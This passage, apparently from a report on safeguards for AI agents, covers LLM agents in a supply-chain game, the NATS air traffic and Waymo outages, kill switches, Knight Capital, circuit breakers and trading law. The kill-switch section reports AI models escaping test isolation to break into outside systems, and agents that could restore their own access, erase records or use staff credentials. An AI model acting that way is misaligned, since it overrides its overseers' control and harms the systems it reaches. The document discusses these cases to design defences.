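A value above 1 means the inconsistency is growing, and in the stock-rule example it is 16. In the games with Qwen, the retailer's orders barely varied, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences grew from week to week. They remained even when customers bought exactly 4 crates every week, so the agents must have caused them.

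Long and colleagues then had the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and used the most common answer. This didn't make the orders noticeably more stable. The agents often overreacted to unfilled orders or overlooked beer already on its way, and asking the same model again usually produces the same mistake.

A budget that limited how much each agent could order worked better. It lowered total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama, but by only 3% for Qwen, which rarely needed it. Telling every agent what customers were currently buying also helped all the models. But when the researchers added five weeks of past demand and an analysis of it, the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone.

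The largest improvement came from training Qwen on thousands of simulated decisions, using one shared model for all four companies. When the researchers trained a separate model for each company on its own costs, orders became only slightly more stable and the extreme ones remained. This is a serious limitation because companies in a real supply chain are often unwilling to share their costs. The game also has just one product and no lorries, so its results are little guide to how agents would cope with a closed port or a bankrupt supplier.

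In another version of the game, Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak link between an agent's autonomy and its company's costs. More autonomy tended to help companies nearer the factory and harm those nearer the customer. This isn't a reason to leave a factory's agent unsupervised, because in the games run by Long and colleagues, orders were least predictable at the factory end of the chain.

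### The air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, lost its automatic processing of flight plans for several hours. The system that failed was conventional software, and no language-model agents were involved. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

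NATS's software had to work out which part of the route crossed British airspace. It found the entry point, then looked for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan; a European system had added them later. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, but it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place, and so placed the aircraft's exit from British airspace before its entry.

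The main system then shut itself off to keep bad data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut itself off too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Both systems ran the same software on the same hardware, so the backup shared the main system's error, much like a checker built on the same AI model as the agent it checks.

Shutting down was safe in the short term. Controllers still had four hours of flight data, and the review found no safety incidents directly caused by the failure. But the stored data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or course, and staff had to enter the changes by hand. Using seven terminals, they could process about 60 plans an hour, while the software handled about 800 in a busy hour. Staff concentrated on aircraft already in the air, while airports held others on the ground. The limit for British airspace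 fell from 360 flights an hour at 11:00 to 30 by 13:00. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

The repair took hours because the flight-plan software kept receiving the same faulty plan. Another system stored incoming plans and deleted each one only after the software confirmed that it had processed the plan. That confirmation never came for the faulty plan, so the plan shut the software down again every time engineers reconnected the two systems. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS waited more than four hours before asking the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help. The company estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

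The review panel thought the system should have been able to set the faulty plan aside and carry on. NATS replied that the software couldn't distinguish one faulty plan from many, so stopping was the safest choice. Frequentis Comsoft added that messages often amend earlier ones, so removing one could corrupt those that follow. A compromise would be to set aside a faulty plan along with all later messages about the same flight, and stop the system only if several flights failed within a few minutes. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received a plan that had just stopped the main system.

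The review panel also considered whether NATS should employ more people to enter flight plans by hand. NATS estimated that matching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 more staff, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. The failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a failure of that size at least once every seven to nine years. They would also make more typing errors than the software. The panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified, but asked NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

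### Waymo in San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Each car was driving itself and waiting for the same small group of people; the cars were not a group of language-model agents dividing up a task.

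Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. The count includes only stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). It works out to roughly one stop for every four or five dark junctions crossed, though some cars may have stopped for reasons other than a dark junction. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this confuses stoppages with cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once.

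At least 63 times, somebody had to go to a car and move it by hand. SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. In January a Waymo representative had described such obstructions as a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Even if the number is small, it is a poor measure of the danger, because a 40-minute delay can be fatal for a patient.

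The backlog made it harder for the city to get help. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes a 5:46 p.m. message about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo stopped offering rides at 6 p.m., after many junctions had been dark for hours, and told its cars to pull over or return to their depots.

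Waymo could have suspended its service earlier, but it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, the cars had coped well in the early hours of the power cut, and the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power were too optimistic. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account, since each car that stopped to send a request was behaving as designed. But the design did not account for the danger of hundreds of cars making a stop that is harmless for one.

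Stalled cars also blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if remote assistants deal with each car separately. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may tell a car at the back of a jam to drive on when it has nowhere to go.

Waymo has since changed its software so that, in a regional power cut, the company can instruct its cars to cross dark junctions without requesting a human check. This removes the backlog of requests, but makes safety at those junctions depend entirely on the software. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence in favour of the change. However, the cars had requested help in the cases that were hardest for the software, and they will now make those crossings without it.

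### Safeguards for physical systems

Rerouting vehicles in stages prevents the swings in the two-road example. Suppose an accident reduces one bridge's capacity from 12 to 9 vehicles a minute while 10 are arriving. Its queue grows by one vehicle a minute, and moving one or two vehicles a minute to the other road stops the growth. Moving all ten would overload the second bridge by eight a minute. The software can move a few vehicles and wait until they reach the second bridge before moving more. But if the accident closes the road, waiting traps more vehicles, so the first step has to be larger.

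With capacity reservations, an agent books a place before it sends a vehicle. A warehouse with four loading bays and half-hour unloading times can handle eight lorries an hour. If 20 lorries divert there in the same hour, a booking system gives the first eight a time and directs the rest to wait where they are or go elsewhere. Air traffic control already does this when it limits flights, by giving each aircraft a take-off time so that it waits on the ground instead of circling in the air. Reservations can fail if agents book places at three warehouses and use only one, so unused bookings need to expire or cost money.

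Falling back to a safe, reduced service keeps part of the system running. In November 2026, Waymo stopped using motorways throughout the United States after a ban in California, but kept driving on other roads (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A day later, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. Waymo said it had reduced its fleet before the storm and then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to an incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). At least two cars still got stuck, one at a flooded junction where it blocked traffic, but with fewer cars on the road there were fewer to rescue.

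Companies can decide in advance when to reduce service. For example, a robotaxi operator could stop sending cars into an area, and move empty ones out, once the average wait for a remote assistant exceeds 30 seconds. Wait time would be a better trigger than the number of stalled cars because it starts to rise before the streets are blocked.

As with the people who review orders, the number of assistants on standby should depend on demand in the worst hour. If a power cut means that each of 800 cars needs a minute of help twice an hour, the fleet needs 27 assistants, even if two are enough on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, has called for federal rules that require backup remote staff for such cases, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Software that halves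 requests would have the same effect as doubling the staff, unless it does so by skipping important checks.

Extra staff can only help if they are trained for the work. NATS had more terminals at its second control centre, in Prestwick, but the staff there had not been trained to enter complete flight plans. NATS's conference-call line for airlines and airports also couldn't cope with demand on the day. The review panel thought a realistic test would have exposed this beforehand, and recommended that airlines, airports and NATS regularly rehearse major failures together.

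## Kill switches and market halts

A kill switch stops an agent, account or firm from acting and usually cancels its open orders. A circuit breaker automatically pauses trading when a price or index crosses a preset threshold. Stopping a trading agent can leave its owner with shares that nobody is watching and half-completed trades.

### From one agent to the whole market

The table lists the usual stops, from narrowest to widest. None of them closes positions, so the account still owns what it has bought and owes what it has sold short.

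| What stops | Who can stop it | Typical trigger | Open orders | Before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its owner, or a program that supervises it | Strange orders, repeated errors | Stay in the market | Correct its record of holdings |
| Its credentials | Owner or broker | A stolen key, an agent that keeps trading | Stay, but the agent can't cancel them | Issue a new key, perhaps with fewer permissions |
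| An account | Broker | A loss limit, suspected fraud | The broker can cancel them | Find the cause and lift the block |
| A firm's market connection | The firm's risk staff, or the exchange | A firm-wide limit, a flood of orders | Depends on settings the firm chose in advance | Compare the firm's records with the exchange's |
| One exchange | The exchange | A technical fault, a sudden price move | Depends on the exchange's rules | Hold an auction |
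| The whole share market | Nobody; it is automatic | A large fall in the S&P 500 | Mostly stay | Hold auctions in every stock |

Suppose an account holds 1,000 shares of ROAR, which trades at $20, and has two orders waiting at the broker. One buys 500 more shares at $19.90. The other is a stop-loss that sells all 1,000 if the price falls to $19. The agent that placed these orders starts behaving oddly, and its owner shuts down the program.

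Both orders remain active, so the account may still buy 500 shares. The other agents in the team and any tasks the agent has scheduled also keep running. When the owner restarts the agent, it may have lost its memory, as Lobstar Wilde had when it gave away its tokens.

Revoking the agent's key stops every copy of the program from trading, even copies the owner can't find, because each one needs the key. But the agent then can't withdraw the order for 500 shares, so the owner or the broker has to do it.

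A stop at the firm's connection halts every agent at once, but it also halts the human traders and customers who use that connection. Wider stops interrupt more harmless trading, which makes staff hesitate to use them.

### Why the agent must not control the switch

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message, but an agent in the middle of a purchase may read the message only after the order has gone out, or may finish its task first. If the owner blocks its connection instead, the agent may treat the block as a technical fault and look for another way to reach the broker.

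In July 2026, OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI start-up Hugging Face. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from 23 November, describes how several large and mid-sized American banks responded. It relies on unnamed banking and industry sources, one of whom concluded that written instructions alone may not prevent unwanted actions.

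The banks are restricting their agents' access to passwords, activity records and critical security controls more tightly. An agent that can read the passwords could restore its own access, and one that can edit the records could remove evidence of what it did. The banks are also studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials, because revoking the agent's own key would not stop it.

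A kill switch can fail with the agent if both depend on the same software or data, as Britain's backup air traffic system failed along with the main one. A trading switch should have its own connection to the broker and its own source of prices. It can also require a regular signal from the agent and halt trading when the signal stops, because a program that has crashed can't send a warning.

Owners also need to test the switch before they rely on it. The drawdown breaker in *AllPath*, for example, remains untested.

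### Cancelling orders and closing positions

Cancelling an order is free and usually takes a fraction of a second, although the market may fill the order before the cancellation arrives. Closing a position requires a new trade, which costs the spread and moves the price.

A switch that cancels everything can increase the danger. In the ROAR example, it removes the stop-loss along with the unwanted purchase. If the price then falls steadily to $17, the account loses $3,000 instead of about $1,000. A better switch cancels the purchase but leaves the stop-loss in place, or has ordinary code take over watching the price.

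A switch that also sells everything avoids this loss, but a faulty price feed can make it sell sound shares. Selling a large position is also expensive because the sale itself lowers the price. If thousands of accounts sell automatically after the same trigger, their sales can start the kind of feedback loop described earlier.

Selling automatically is therefore easiest to justify for a small account that holds heavily traded shares. For a large position, it is usually safer to cancel the orders that would add to it and let a person decide how quickly to sell.

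### A stop halfway through a hedge

Suppose an agent expects ROAR to do better than the market. It buys 5,000 shares for $100,000 and plans to sell short $100,000 of an index fund. If the market and ROAR both fall 3%, the shares lose $3,000 and the short sale gains $3,000. But if a kill switch stops the agent after it buys the shares and before it sells the fund short, the same fall costs the account $3,000.

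With a daily volatility of 2%, ROAR typically moves 0.78% in an hour, which changes the value of the shares by about $780. Selling the shares would cost the owner $100 in spread, plus market impact. Completing the hedge would cost much less, since selling 200 units of the fund costs about $2 in spread if it trades at $500 with a spread of one cent.

But the cheapest option isn't always right. If the agent was supposed to buy only $10,000 of ROAR, the hedge protects the account against a general market fall but not against bad news about ROAR. If a false record of holdings triggered the switch, the short sale may already have gone through, and a second short sale would create a new risk.

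A well-designed switch would check the holdings with the broker and allow only trades that reduce the largest possible loss. A person can then decide whether to keep the hedged position or close both halves.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its conventional software, which involved no AI agents, made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the most detailed account. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

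The fault was in Knight's order router, SMARS, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter added up the shares already traded so that Power Peg would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still stopped.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused a marker, or flag, that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function Knight meant to delete. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody else checked. The flag now started Power Peg on that server and the new function on the other seven.

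Without a working counter, Power Peg kept trading after each customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders had been filled, but this information never reached SMARS. The software traded more than 397 million shares from 212 small orders, or about 1.9 million shares per order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74.

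Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before trading began or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's internal accounts when the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight added an average of almost $150 million of positions a minute that morning, so it would have reached an automatic limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, and it was slow and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

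Technicians searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. One fix they tried, a natural response to a sudden fault, was to undo the recent change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. If they had disconnected SMARS first, the same mistake would have done no damage in the market.

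The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their loss limits.

If someone had disconnected SMARS after five minutes, Knight would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion, assuming they built up at the average pace. The loss would have been about $51 million if it had shrunk in proportion, and possibly less, because market impact costs grow faster than the size of a position.

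Disconnecting SMARS would not have closed those positions. Knight had bought and sold short nearly equal amounts of stock, but in different companies, and its own trading had affected the prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Knight had therefore probably bought many shares at inflated prices and sold others too cheaply.

Comparing the number of shares bought with the number ordered could have detected the fault without any forecast of prices or losses. If customers ask a router to buy 10,000 shares and it has already bought 10,000, the next purchase must be wrong. The SEC found that SMARS had no such control. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, also lists controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. The same comparison would work for a group of AI agents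 if code outside the agents kept the count.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send mistaken orders. A kill switch that reacts only to the kind of error behind the previous accident will likewise miss errors of other kinds.

### Keeping a business running after a stop

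Staff will use a kill switch sooner if the business can manage without the agent. According to Business Standard, American banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they have to shut down an agent. They are also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had started, since these could continue after the agent has stopped.

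The banks are limiting how long agents can run and how much work they can do, which caps the damage if a stop comes late. The article covers agents in many parts of a bank, including payments and wealth management, rather than trading specifically. No bank had suffered a similar incident by then. A bank that is reviewing a kill switch is still far from having one that works, and the article doesn't report how many banks have a working switch.

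A backup needs enough capacity to be useful. If a bank's agents check 1,000 payments for fraud each hour and 20 employees can each check 10, the employees can check only a fifth of the payments if the agents are stopped, so the bank has to decide in advance which payments to check first.

Breeden has also asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions when a cyberattack disrupts them. Ukraine introduced such a scheme in 2022.

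### Pausing a single stock

At the time of the 2010 flash crash, the American share market had a circuit breaker that would have paused trading after a fall of 10%. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 9%, so shares kept trading. Only the E-mini futures contract paused. Regulators later approved price bands for individual stocks, under a system called Limit Up–Limit Down.

The bands follow the stock's price over the preceding five minutes. An unsigned glossary by Tapeboard gives their widths as 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the type of stock and the time of day. If ROAR's reference price is $20 and its band is 10%, the stock can trade between $18 and $22. An order to sell at a penny won't execute. If the price stays at the edge of the band, the exchange pauses trading in that stock.

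Because the bands move with the price, they stop sudden falls but not steady ones. If ROAR fell by 1% every minute, it would trade about 2.5% below its average over the preceding five minutes, so it would stay inside even a 5% band while losing 45% of its value in an hour.

Exchanges also screen individual orders. The NYSE, for example, rejects limit orders priced too far from the current market. These checks resemble the price gates that developers put between an agent and a broker, but the agent's owner can't switch them off.

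### Pausing the whole market

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. The current version compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
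| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, the thresholds today are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so after a 7% halt the index can fall almost another 6 percentage points before trading stops again.

The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by representatives of the exchanges and their industry advisers, describes how it works. Software checks the index every second and sends out a message when the index crosses a threshold. Each exchange then halts trading in the stocks it lists. In March 2020 this worked for all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds involved.

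An agent's open orders may remain on an exchange during a halt. According to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the exchange cancels hidden orders in NYSE-listed stocks but keeps market orders that are already waiting. Traders can still cancel their orders. Nasdaq keeps open orders unless the customer cancels them, according to the CTA Plan's *MWCB SIP Overview*.

Suppose an agent sends a market order to sell ROAR just before a halt, when the price is about $20. If the order is still waiting when trading restarts at $18.50, it executes at roughly that price. An agent that loses its connection during the halt can't cancel the order, so its developer has to decide in advance whether ordinary code should cancel such orders.

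Trading in each stock restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and tries to find a single price at which many of them can trade. Nasdaq says that if it can't find a price within the permitted range, it extends the halt by five minutes and widens the range by 5% in the direction of the buying or selling pressure. In March 2020 every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

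The halts could have left some traders with only one half of a hedged trade. Share trading stopped automatically, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its futures manually, about a minute later. Around 4,400 futures and options contracts traded there in that minute, and those trades stood. The share-options exchanges nullified about 5,000 trades reported after the halts. A trader who bought futures in Chicago and hedged them with share options during that minute could therefore have kept the futures and lost the hedge. The MWCB Working Group doesn't report whether this happened to anyone.

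Since October 2020, Chicago's stock-index futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so that share traders can see a price first. No equivalent coordination exists at night. This lack of coordination matters more if many customers use agents that look for trades around the clock. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver proposes extending coordinated halts to the hours before the market opens.

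### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trader who expects the market to close has a reason to sell while it is still open. If many do so, the circuit breaker helps cause the fall that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The opposite is a cooling-off effect, in which traders become more cautious as the price nears the threshold.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors in the model can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they want to hold fewer shares when one is likely. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which makes a halt more likely and so gives other investors a reason to sell.

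The researchers then examined trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, reports that as the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, trading volume rose, and downward moves became more likely. These patterns fit the model. However, the market comes close to a threshold only after a large fall, and the news behind that fall can also make prices volatile.

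China's experience is more suggestive. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker with a 5% threshold, but soon abolished it after it stopped trading on two of the first four days. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that hit their price ceilings during the market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards the ceiling became six times as strong when the market index came within 3% of the breaker's threshold.

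Studies disagree about how traders behave near the price limits on individual Chinese stocks. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) found that buy orders disappeared and sell orders surged near the lower limit on crash days. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that traders became more cautious near both limits, especially the lower one. A stock at its limit can often continue to trade, whereas a market-wide halt stops all trading, so neither study settles how traders behave when a circuit breaker is about to trigger.

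In October 1997, American stock markets halted trading for half an hour after the Dow had fallen 4.5%. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second halt closed the market for the day. Many in the industry believed that the thresholds for halting trading had contributed to the selling because they were low and close together.

The MWCB Working Group, however, saw no magnet effect at the 7% or 13% threshold in March 2020. It based this on the S&P 500, which fell as much as 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and fell 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. The WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

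The exchanges run the circuit breakers and have an interest in showing that they work. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so traders had little or no time to rush. The halt on 18 March is a fairer test because prices had been falling for about two hours. Shortly before it, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was similar to January's in most groups of stocks, which is evidence against a rush, though from only one day.

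A rush seems most likely when a threshold falls within ordinary price swings or when the halt will last until the next day. The American 7% threshold is less exposed to both problems than China's 5% was. Chen also argues that a breaker shouldn't depend on the price alone. He saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working in March 2020, so trading might have been fine without the halts.

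One alternative is to halt trading when prices become too volatile, instead of after they fall by a set amount. The theoretical study *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that this would reduce the harmful side effects. It would also let a slow fall continue as long as the market stayed orderly.

There is no evidence yet of how AI agents behave when a market is close to the threshold for a halt. An agent can check every second how far the index is from that threshold, and its owner can tell it to sell when the index is down 6.5%. If thousands of owners do this, their agents will form a feedback loop just before the index reaches the threshold. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated traders with stop-loss rules and found price limits and circuit breakers about equally effective, but its model did not include selling in anticipation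 of a halt.

### A stop aimed at AI agents

In her speech of 30 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". This was one of several questions she suggested simulations could explore, along with whether agents' goals could take account of public policy. She didn't propose a rule or a threshold, or make clear whether a stop would apply to everyone or only to AI agents.

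Some reports made the kill switch sound more definite than the speech did. AGCC wrote that Breeden had called for one. Seers more accurately described it as one of several measures under consideration. Insurance Journal reported that in April the Bank of England had rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

A stop that applied only to AI agents would need a way to recognise their orders. This would be fairly easy at Robinhood, where each outside agent trades in a dedicated account. It would be harder if a person placed the order on an AI model's advice, or if a model set a target price and ordinary code traded hours later. Owners would also have a reason not to label their agents if only labelled agents could be halted.

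The authorities would also have to detect that agents were acting together before their orders moved prices. Each broker sees only its own customers' orders, so brokers would have to share information quickly. Brokers could hold every agent's order for one second while a shared system counts how many agents are placing sell orders. ROAR's price typically moves only 0.01% in a second, so the delay would cost most owners little, but it would seriously disadvantage a firm whose software continuously offers to buy and sell.

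Choosing a threshold would also be difficult. In the earlier group of 1,000 agents, an average of 10% sell each day. An alarm set to go off when 20% want to sell would almost never do so if the agents decided independently. If their decisions had a correlation of just 0.1, it could go off every week or two, often because of ordinary news. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but could miss a dangerous wave of selling in a stock with few buyers.

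The strongest objection to such a stop is that agents may also be buying. Suppose they account for a share s of the selling and a share b of the buy orders. If each sale moves the price more when fewer buy orders remain, in inverse proportion, stopping all agents multiplies the fall by

(1 − s) / (1 − b)

If agents account for 50% of the selling and 20% of the buy orders, halting them multiplies the price fall by 0.625, so a fall of 8% becomes one of 5%. If their share of the buy orders is 60% instead, the multiplier is 1.25 and the fall grows to 10%. A regulator would need to know these shares during a crisis, because agents that usually buy may already have withdrawn. Other buyers might also wait if they expect the agents to resume selling when the halt ends.

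Limiting how fast agents can sell would be less drastic than a halt. Each agent could keep buying but could sell only a set number of shares per minute. This would slow a feedback loop and give other buyers time to arrive. Agents would also have less reason to rush to sell before the limit took effect, since they could still sell afterward.

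## What the law requires and who bears the loss

Neither the United States nor the EU has a law specifically about AI agents that trade. The rules that apply were written for brokers and firms that use automated trading, and they mainly protect the brokers and the market. A customer whose agent makes a bad trade will usually bear the loss.

Suppose a customer of an American broker puts $20,000 into an account for an outside agent to trade and asks the agent to buy $900 of ROAR. The agent confuses dollars with shares and orders 900 shares, and the order fills completely at $20.02 a share, for $18,018. The next morning, bad news lowers the price to $18, and the customer sells. The customer loses $1,818, instead of the about $91 they would have lost on the 45 shares they wanted.

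### The American market-access rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. It also applies when they let customers use that access, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

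The federal rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

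The order for 900 shares would probably pass every check. It costs less than the cash in the account, the price matches the market, the size is ordinary, and no similar order came before it. The broker could cap orders from agents at $1,000, but the rule lets the broker choose the limit. The rule's stated purpose is to limit the broker's own financial exposure, and a customer who pays in full creates very little exposure. If the agent had offered $200.20 a share, or sent the same order repeatedly within a minute, the broker's controls should have stopped the order.

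The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't rely on the code gates in a customer's agent, however good they are. It can assign certain regulatory checks by contract to another registered broker that knows the end customer better, but it can't assign the credit, price and size limits. It remains responsible for the whole system. An agent's developer or an AI company can take over those regulatory checks only if it is a registered broker or dealer and a customer of the first broker.

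The rule may not cover every retail order, because dealers fill many small investors' orders from their own holdings. A broker that sends its orders to such a dealer may not have market access as the rule defines it, but it still has a general duty to supervise its business.

Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle the SEC's charges under this rule, a small fraction of its trading loss. SEC staff have also published guidance, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), but the commission has neither approved nor disapproved it.

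### The EU's rules for algorithmic trading

EU law goes into more detail about the trading software. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) binds investment firms that trade by algorithm. Suppose an investment firm, rather than a private customer, runs the agent that buys ROAR.

Before launch, the firm must test the agent away from its live trading systems. The tests must ensure that the agent doesn't behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off when necessary. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch and every substantial update. The firm must also set limits on the number of securities the agent trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it uses.

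Once the agent is trading, Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and size of each order and on the number of messages sent to the market. It also requires a control that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm can override a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have checked the trade and a designated person has authorised it.

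Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team to monitor trading as it happens. Alerts must appear within five seconds. At the pace of Knight Capital's error, a firm would add about $12 million of unwanted positions in that time.

Article 12 requires a "kill functionality", meaning that the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The article doesn't require the firm to reverse completed trades, so the kill functionality would leave the 900 shares in the account.

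A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for meeting these duties and must know enough about the software to do so. An investment firm that builds an agent on Anthropic's or OpenAI's model can't pass the responsibility to the AI company.

An order may still fall under these rules if a person approves it. On 26 February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm determines even one parameter of the order other than where to send it, even if people intervene. An agent that chooses to buy 900 shares and then waits for someone to tap "yes" would meet this definition. The regulation exempts software from testing only if it does no more than choose investments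 and people execute the orders without automation.

According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA's briefing is non-binding guidance and firms don't have to "comply or explain", but they should take it seriously as a statement of what supervisors expect.

A private customer isn't an investment firm and so has none of these duties. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders to an exchange under the firm's trading code, must put every client's orders through its own controls. It must also examine each client's strategies, controls, finances and disciplinary history. An ordinary retail interface probably doesn't count as direct access, because the broker's system decides when and where to send the order. If it doesn't count, it is unclear how many of these duties apply to a broker whose customer supplies the algorithm.

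### Whether trading agents are high-risk under the AI Act

A trading agent is not high-risk under the EU's AI Act merely because it trades. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer quoted in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026), reads the Act the same way but warns that this position is "not necessarily permanent".

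If an agent did count as high-risk, Article 14 would require its provider to design it so that the people overseeing it could understand its limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so an agent could trade without approval and still comply.

In transport, the high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. A system that controls a city's traffic lights could qualify, but software that only plans a haulier's routes probably would not.

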